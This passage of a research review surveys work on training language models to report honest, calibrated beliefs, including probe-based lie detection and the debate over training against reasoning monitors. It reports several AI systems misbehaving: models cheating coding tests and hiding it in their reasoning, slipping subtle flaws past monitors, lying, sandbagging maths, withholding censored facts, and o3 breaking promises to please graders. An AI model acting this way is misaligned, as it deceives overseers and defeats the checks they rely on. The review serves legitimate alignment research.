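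A model's judgment of its own answer can also supply a target. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, showed a model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "True". This could help with Sydney if the model recognizes the mistake when it sees it. Models tend to approve whatever answer they are shown, so Hedna and colleagues compared this probability with the probability of "True" for several alternative answers. Training Llama 3.2-3B towards this signal cut its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.050.

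That is a large improvement in calibration, but the signal is a poor measure of belief. The formula for the comparison is

signal = e^(P/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(P/τ) over the answer and its alternatives)

where P is the probability of "True" and τ is a setting that controls how far apart the results are. With the value used for this model, 0.7, and four alternatives, the signal can't exceed 51%, even if the model is completely sure that its answer is true and the others are false. Low numbers suit a model that is often wrong, and they would also understate its firmest beliefs.

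### A consistency target that needed an answer key

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state its own sampling consistency. Cacioli preregistered the method and success criteria. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right.

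This filter ruined the experiment because it left 1,107 questions, most of them with a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. After training, it stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered plan was to stop at that point.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format. But the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, probably because 85% of the training questions had either no right answers or ten. Answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers at 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy on trivia was still only 49.7%, so training had changed the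 answers as well as the confidence. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test absent from training rose from 54% to 77%, perhaps because the model now gave shorter replies in a more regular format. These results come from one model and one training run, using a method chosen after the first had failed.

The repaired version's targets measure how often the model's answers are right, so despite the study's title, it doesn't test whether a model can learn to report its own consistency. A model that nearly always answers Sydney would usually learn to state 5%. The original filter kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so the share of right answers was the same as the share of the most common answer. The two differ on the 893 questions that the repair added, and from those the model learned to flag questions it tends to get wrong. The original failure isn't evidence against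 consistency targets either, because the targets hardly varied, and such targets teach a model very little, whatever they are based on.

### Training on truth can still produce a measure of consistency

Training confidence on the truth may not produce a measure of truth. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They then tested the models on topics held out of training, which in medicine included ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases.

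The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read accuracy and consistency directly from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option, and consistency was the usual sampling consistency. On a question with four options, a model that puts 95% on Sydney and 5% on Canberra, the correct answer, has an accuracy of 0.05 and a consistency of 0.86. These values are far enough apart to show which one the model's confidence follows.

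Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. These estimates had almost no correlation with the model's actual accuracy (0.04). The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe on its final activations, and trained both to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. On the held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73, and it improved for every model on every set of questions.

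But the errors had a pattern. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was high where the model reliably chose the right option and also where it reliably chose the same wrong one. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is what random guessing would give, although on many questions the model's accuracy was close to zero. This is how confidence would behave if it followed consistency. On arithmetic it followed accuracy almost perfectly, even for consistent mistakes:

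| Qwen3.5-9B, held-out topics | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, probe halfway through the network | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, probe halfway through the network | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The likely explanation is that some held-out topics were closer to the training topics than others. The held-out arithmetic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. Ophthalmology is much further from the rest of medicine. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency there too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

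Early in training, confidence began to follow consistency. Later it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it kept following consistency on held-out science and medical topics. In arithmetic, confidence switched to following accuracy almost immediately, and it did so on the held-out topic too.

The probe read consistency from activations at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its answer. To test whether the result depended on that position, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency in science and medicine, but most of accuracy's advantage in arithmetic disappeared. So the consistency signal does not depend on the network's final layers, though predicting accuracy well seems to.

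Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, since the model can read this property of its own state for any question. Predicting accuracy is more like third-person knowledge. The model learns where it tends to go wrong, much as an outside observer could, and this helps only on similar questions. Introspection may not distinguish a firm false belief from a firm true one. If so, the model could not discover by introspection that Sydney is wrong, and a model whose confidence was trained on the truth about medicine would probably still report high confidence in Sydney.

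For a user, that is a serious weakness of truth targets. An overseer might be content with the result, but would need to know whether the number reflects the model's consistency or its record on similar questions, which the number alone doesn't show.

These experiments differ from ordinary honesty training because the confidence came from a trained probe, and the added weights left the adapted model unable to answer questions. The developer would have to keep the original model to give the answers, and training would not have changed what that model says or believes. Part of the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 may also come from comparing a stated number with a probe reading, rather than from training. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions that models answered without reasoning.

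### Why rewarding truth can make a model honest

A model trained to match the truth still does best, given the information it has, by reporting what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the referee is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review later confirms, the best strategy is to call whatever seems most likely. The referee will sometimes make a wrong call because the linesmen were wrong, but the call is still honest.

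Similarly, a model that is 95% sure Sydney is Australia's capital expects the best Brier score from stating 95%. Because Sydney is wrong, training repeatedly penalizes the model for this. The model may learn that the capital is Canberra, which changes its belief. Or it may learn to state 5% on such questions while still acting as if Sydney were the capital. It has then learned to predict the grader, and its reports no longer match its behavior. Rewarding correct answers as well, as RLCR does, should favor the first outcome, because a correct answer with high confidence gets a higher reward than a wrong answer with low confidence.

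Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that the same training can produce accuracy and honesty if developers design the data and reward for both. Their predictor takes a true-or-false statement and returns a probability. It is *disinterested* because training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions, such as a satisfied user. They call a predictor honest if it is calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest predictor can still make mistakes. The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement deserves after updating a broad set of starting assumptions on all the data.

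Ordinary training on text teaches a model what people write, including their errors. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label every record as either a fact or a *communication act*, which records that someone said something. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results count as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plainer account of the same design, gives the example of a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would record who made the claim and in what context, and the predictor would estimate how likely it is to be true.

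A made-up case shows what this could achieve. Suppose three travel blogs call Sydney the capital and one government gazette says Canberra. A model that imitated these sources would say Sydney three times in four. Now suppose the two cities start out equally likely, and that a blog names Sydney 60% of the time if Sydney is the capital and 40% of the time if Canberra is. The gazette is right 99% of the time. If the sources are independent, the odds of Sydney against Canberra are

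(0.6 ÷ 0.4)³ × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.034

which is a probability of about 3%. The predictor would reach a low number for Sydney without anyone supplying the answer, and that number would also be its belief, so the two targets would no longer conflict.

The design adds a component called the Explainer so that the predictor can be trained on claims nobody has labeled. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer must offer "X is true" as one possible explanation. The predictor assigns that explanation a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the explanation helps account for the records.

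The same setup is meant to make deception unlikely. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to give many coordinated false answers, each of which moves it away from the training target, and training doesn't reward it for giving them. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities are small but have not measured either in a working system.

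### Claims that nobody can check

One objection Bengio and colleagues raise to their own proposal is that nearly all records outside science and mathematics are communication acts, so the predictor might never learn what it means for an everyday claim to be true rather than widely asserted. They reply that one fact can explain what many people say in many contexts, which is simpler than explaining each statement separately. But they say developers would have to test this premise.

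They also concede that the predictor could know things it can't express in words. In a talk summarized as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio says such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The posterior can be wrong if the data or the starting assumptions are poor. The paper states what the sorting of records must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. Since the design doesn't start from an existing language model, its guarantees wouldn't cover the models developers have now.

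The objection from Friedl and colleagues is more fundamental, and they say it also applies to this design. Suppose a grader is right about every training question but would be wrong about some harder ones. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that predicts the grader's verdict then earn exactly the same reward. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable model over another, it may produce either. If the grader makes predictable mistakes *during* training, the result is worse, because every model that earns the maximum reward predicts the grader's verdict.

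If graders think Sydney is the capital of Australia and reward that answer, a model could learn to say Sydney 95% of the time while knowing that the capital is Canberra. Switching to a consistency target wouldn't help, because that target trains the model's stated confidence to match how often it gives an answer. The model would learn to state 95% confidence in an answer it doesn't believe. Its answers reveal its beliefs only if it gives them honestly.

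The theorem about perfect graders shows only that training *may* go wrong, and it assumes that the training method favors neither of the two kinds of model. Bengio and colleagues are in effect betting that their method favors the truthful kind, because "X is true" explains more of the data than "a grader would say that X is true". That seems plausible where the data include instrument readings as well as what people say. If one lake really is deeper than another, that explains both the sonar readings and what geographers write. For a forecast about 2050, or any question on which the only evidence is what people say, "informed people believe X" may explain the data just as well as "X is true".

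They suggest checking for this by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something someone said, and by testing whether the answers hold across paraphrases and translations. If the two questions always got the same answer, even for claims people are known to get wrong, the predictor would have learned what people say instead of what is true. Different answers would be encouraging, but on a question nobody can settle, they would not show that the answer given as fact was right.

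## Whether a belief measure should be trained on or kept for checking

Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a model about a claim both as a fact and as something people say. This is also a belief measure, so a developer could reward the model for doing well on it. The model's score would probably improve, but the developer would learn less from it. A *held-out measure* is one that a developer keeps out of training and uses to check the result. Researchers disagree about whether readings of a model's internal state, such as probes, should ever be used for anything but checking.

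### The case against training on readings of thoughts

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, gives the strictest rule. Developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on the results of analyzing that method, because they need the analysis to find out when the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the underlying argument in 2022: training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

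Mowshowitz's main evidence concerns written reasoning, not activations. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests exit early, and lowered the reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. At first this worked well, and the model became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it still cheated but wrote reasoning that looked harmless. Mowshowitz thinks training finds honest behavior first because it is easier to discover than fooling the monitor, even though fooling the monitor earns the most reward. A developer who checked only early in training would conclude that the method was safe.

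Mowshowitz's rule applies to more than rewards. If developers use a monitor to find tasks that allow cheating, and fix only those, the remaining opportunities will be ones the monitor misses. OpenAI also raised this possibility, though it had found no evidence of the effect. Keeping reasoning out of training altogether is also hard. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding a model for safe-looking outputs alone can make its reasoning look safe too, because the model may generalize from one to the other.

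Developers have also trained on models' reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 to the training signal, and one of them went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI has reported a similar accident, and Redwood Research's review of that report describes how a general test could miss the damage. If a grader penalized a model only in the rare cases when its reasoning mentioned a misaligned goal, the model could learn to leave out just those mentions. Its reasoning would remain as informative about everything else, so an average score for how well monitors can read it would not change.

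### The case for research

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that nobody yet knows whether the rule is right. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internal states differently. Some goals may be easier to specify using internal states, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

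Nanda also questions how much a developer would lose by training on these tools, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as a final test. Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, replied that what matters is having some detector left over. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the model's reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. But if training on the activations makes bad behavior disappear, the model may have learned to disguise its activations, and the developer has nothing further to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many things, so a method that defeats linear probes might leave other kinds of probe working.

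Both could be right, because Schoen mainly worries about what companies will do before the research is finished. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the technique's critics.

### A design in which the loop stays open

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about ordinary language models but makes an exception for a different kind of system. His example is compassion, where people feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward must respond to a belief. Byrnes thinks this can work because beliefs and desires are stored separately and learn in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs it was computed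 from, so it doesn't push those beliefs to become unreadable.

In February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. Suppose such a system already has two plans for deceiving someone, one that sets off a detector and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system use it more often. So separating beliefs from desires removes one way of defeating the detector but still leaves this one.

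Another argument compares how hard it is for a model to disguise a feature with how hard it is to give up the misbehavior. If a model has to represent which lake is deeper in a readable form to pack the right cable, disguising that representation will make it pack the wrong one, so a probe that reads it would be hard to evade. If the probe instead reads an incidental trace that the model never uses, training can change the trace with little effect on performance. Nanda similarly argues that a probe has to be very robust when the model can do well on a task only by evading it, but when there is also an acceptable way to do well, evading the probe only has to be harder to learn than that alternative.

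This seems the most useful way to frame the question, but it requires knowing what a probe measures and whether the model relies on it, and developers rarely know either.

### Does the reward flow back through the reading?

A training algorithm can calculate how to change the activations to improve a probe's score, or it can treat the score as an ordinary reward and learn only from which replies scored well. Nanda is more worried about the first method. The toxicity penalty on Gemma, which used that method, slightly weakened the probe used in training but did not weaken newly fitted probes.

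But blocking that route is not enough, since Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a frozen detector, as Byrnes's correction would predict. One commenter on Nanda's post even expected reinforcement learning to be the more dangerous method, because evasion calculated against one probe may work only on that probe, while evasion learned by trial and error may work on others too. No experiment described here compares the two methods directly.

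A direct route does not always do visible harm, either. CREDO's confidence readout and consistency training on activations both used one and gave good results. Both trained toward something the developers actually wanted, either the outcome or the model's own unpressured state, and nothing else in training worked against that target. But neither experiment checked whether an unrelated probe could read the model's beliefs as well after training as before.

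### Do errors in the reading pay?

The model's other rewards seem to matter more. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) discusses work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who divide the reward into a part for the output and a part for the reasoning. They call the two parts *aligned*, *orthogonal* or *in conflict*, depending on whether improving one helps, doesn't affect or hurts the other. They predicted that only conflict would make reasoning harder to monitor, and their experiments showed that it did.

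The same distinction applies to the probe experiments. OpenAI's coding model was rewarded for passing tests, which cheating made easier, so the monitor's penalty conflicted with the rest of the reward. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector conflicted with the raters' preferences. In Goodfire's RLFR, by contrast, a good correction earned as much reward as fooling the probe.

This gives a developer training on belief a test to run before training starts. Suppose users rate a confident answer one point higher than a hedged one, and a probe subtracts two points whenever it detects that the model is less sure than it sounds. If the probe catches every such answer, false confidence loses one point. If the model finds phrasing that the probe catches only 30% of the time, false confidence gains an average of 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 0.4 points. Raising the penalty to four points would turn that gain into a loss,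 but phrasing that the probe catches 20% of the time would still gain 0.2. Removing the extra point for confidence would remove any gain from fooling the probe.

### Does an independent measure remain?

Matt MacDermott, also cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, gives an example of why a held-out measure is useful. Suppose nine out of ten ways of training a model produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to beat it in training. If the developer trains on the test, every model passes and still only 10% are aligned. If the developer keeps the test out of training and discards the models that fail, out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

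Discarding models is also a form of selection, as Mowshowitz would point out. But it chooses among a few finished models, whereas training adjusts a single model over thousands of steps. About one in six models would pass the test here. Passing also raises the odds that a model is aligned only by a fixed factor. If 1% of models were aligned to begin with, about 8% of those that passed would be aligned.

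A second measure must also make different mistakes from the first. Suppose a probe used in training and a held-out probe each catch 80 lies out of 100. After training, the remaining lies will tend to resemble the 20 that the first probe missed. If the two probes' errors are unrelated, the held-out probe catches about 16 of those 20. If it misses 15 of the same lies, it catches only five, even though it still catches 80 of the original 100.

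This is why Nanda is wary of refitting a probe every hundred steps and training against each new version. A model trained against a long series of probes may end up with no representation that any probe can read. If the developer trains against one frozen probe instead, they can probably still fit a new one that works after training. However, refitting may well make the training itself more effective.

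Different kinds of measure can also work together in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip subtle flaws into code. The model used its reasoning to design better flaws when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the code was harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. Reasoning no longer helped it when the reward included both monitors. OpenAI's monitor, by contrast, saw the reasoning but not the code changes, so the model could defeat it by leaving its plans out of the reasoning. A developer who measures belief with stated confidence, a paraphrase test and a probe might therefore get better results from training on two of them than on one, but would have only one left for checking.

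### Refitting a lie detector after training

A developer could keep one detector out of training, then fit it to the trained model. The best evidence on how well this works is a June 2026 UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney. It tested four detectors on prompted lies in 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Its more important test was on models that had learned to lie in training.

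That test needed models that believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. The researchers looked at seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. So the researchers made 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, or made up academic citations.

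To make each model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret behavior and collected the model's replies. They threw out any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then trained the model on the rest without the instructions. They tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model trained to believe the user was a woman wrote *allée*, the feminine form. The gender models based on the older Qwen acted on their belief in 60% of such cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

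This is evidence of belief in the sense of *use*, since the models relied on the hidden claim in tasks that didn't ask about it. The researchers then fitted three of the detectors separately to each trained model. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
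|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still gave lies higher scores than honest answers about three times in four, so its scores were still somewhat informative. But the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and at that threshold it did little better than guessing. Someone with labeled lies from the trained model could choose a better threshold, but a developer trying to find out whether a model lies doesn't have those labels.

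The researchers also gave ordinary, untrained models the secret instructions about gender in a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.85, so training had probably weakened it. The other two did badly even here, which suggests that they don't work on this kind of lie.

These results give less reason to hope that fitting a new probe after training would work. The researchers fitted their probes after training, and nobody had trained the models to evade detection. A model trained against a related probe could be even harder to read. But all 13 models came from two closely related Qwen models and learned their secrets by imitating prompted replies, so lies learned another way might be represented differently inside the model.

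### Why the judge of reasoning did well

The fourth detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the model's written reasoning along with its reply. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. The detector scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because earlier filtering had kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of lying models reveal the truth in their reasoning, and the judge catches 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The judge would then catch 58% of all lying models, but a test restricted to those that reveal the truth would give a catch rate of 90%.

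This bias is hard to avoid. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can expose. They can rely less on reasoning by using behavior in new tasks as the proof, as with the French translations, but this still leaves out beliefs that affect neither reasoning nor behavior in those tasks.

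Cooney describes two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that they add useful evidence to other checks, and the *strong hope* is that they support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a harmful goal". If half the models a developer checks are lying, and a detector is right 82% of the time about both liars and honest models, a model it clears still has an 18% chance of being a liar. The study therefore supports the weak hope at most.

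### Models that withhold what they know

Some models conceal things even though no researcher trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied open models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models refuse some questions and answer others falsely, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know more than they usually say.

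The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, 90 of them for the final test. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, keeping a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 answers and passed a check by another model. They counted how many of these facts each censored model revealed across ten answers to every question. The smaller of their two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% at first and 73% after training on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects.

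The training examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have known them already. Censored models are therefore a good test for belief training, because they separate changes in what a model says from changes in what it knows more clearly than most other tests do. If a developer trains a censored model to say what it believes, without including the censored subjects in the training data, and the model then gives many more facts about them in ordinary answers, the training has changed what it says and not what it knows.

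The test needs a comparison model, since training on ordinary conversations also made the models more truthful, perhaps because almost any further training weakens the censorship. Only an improvement beyond that would be evidence for the honesty training. If a model never states a fact, it may not know the fact or may still be hiding it, and no method that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the false answers. Even a model that can report a fact might have learned it only as something that foreign newspapers say.

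The researchers also found a promising held-out measure. When they showed a censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, it judged the reply's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking it directly whether it had said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model reported errors more often after truthful replies than after false ones. A model may have learned to deny errors in its own replies without learning to deny the same errors in replies attributed to another model.

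Linear probes did nearly as well as this self-judgment on the smaller model, but worse on the larger one. They still did better than probes did on the UK institute's models, perhaps partly because the censored models lied about public facts, while the institute's models lied about themselves and what they knew of the user. A developer may therefore find it easier to check a model's beliefs about lakes than to check whether it has a secret goal.

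### Implanting opposite beliefs

A model can also pass every honesty test because it believes its grader rewards honesty. It would then say what it believes only as long as it expected to be rewarded for doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this by changing what a model believes about the grader and observing how it behaves.

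They make two copies of a model and train each on synthetic documents, the method that produced deep false beliefs about baking. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the measure is

gap = rate of a behavior when the grader prefers it − rate of the same behavior when the grader prefers the opposite

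A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.

Teaching a model only what graders prefer would not be enough to show whether it is trying to please them. If a model learned that graders prefer double quotation marks and began to use them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw models make such inferences in early trials. Teaching the model that the grader and the user want opposite things removes this ambiguity. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may disbelieve them or recognize a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the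 work, say that prompt-based tests are bound to fail as a reliable measurement for this reason.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

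| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A developer who tested the late version only under the second condition would have seen a model that kept its promises 91% of the time. Its honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted, much more than it had earlier in training.

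To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gap slightly favored the grader for the version trained to please users, which the researchers attributed to weak training of that version. They also tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

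Developers could adapt this to stated confidence. They would teach one copy of a trained model that graders reward bold answers while users want accurate doubt, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first copy reported 95% confidence about Baikal and the second reported 60%, the model's reports would depend on what it had learned about graders, and the training would have taught it to give answers that graders reward more than to report its belief. Implanting opposite beliefs about the lakes themselves would instead test whether a probe or a confidence score changes along with the model's decisions about cables. If the decisions changed and the measure did not, it would not be measuring the belief behind them.

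Both tests depend on the implanted belief taking hold, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but later reward hacking still made the model misaligned more generally. The method also takes a lot of training, since testing every pair of preferences required 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that their single model, which treats any tagged fact in its prompt as true, could make such audits faster, though it would bring back some of the risk that the model notices the test.

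Højmark and colleagues report having to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Models could often repeat the implanted preferences when asked but failed to recall them during complicated tasks. A large gap is therefore much more informative than a small one. If a newly trained model shows no gap, it may be honest regardless of the grader's preferences, or it may not have taken the grader into account.
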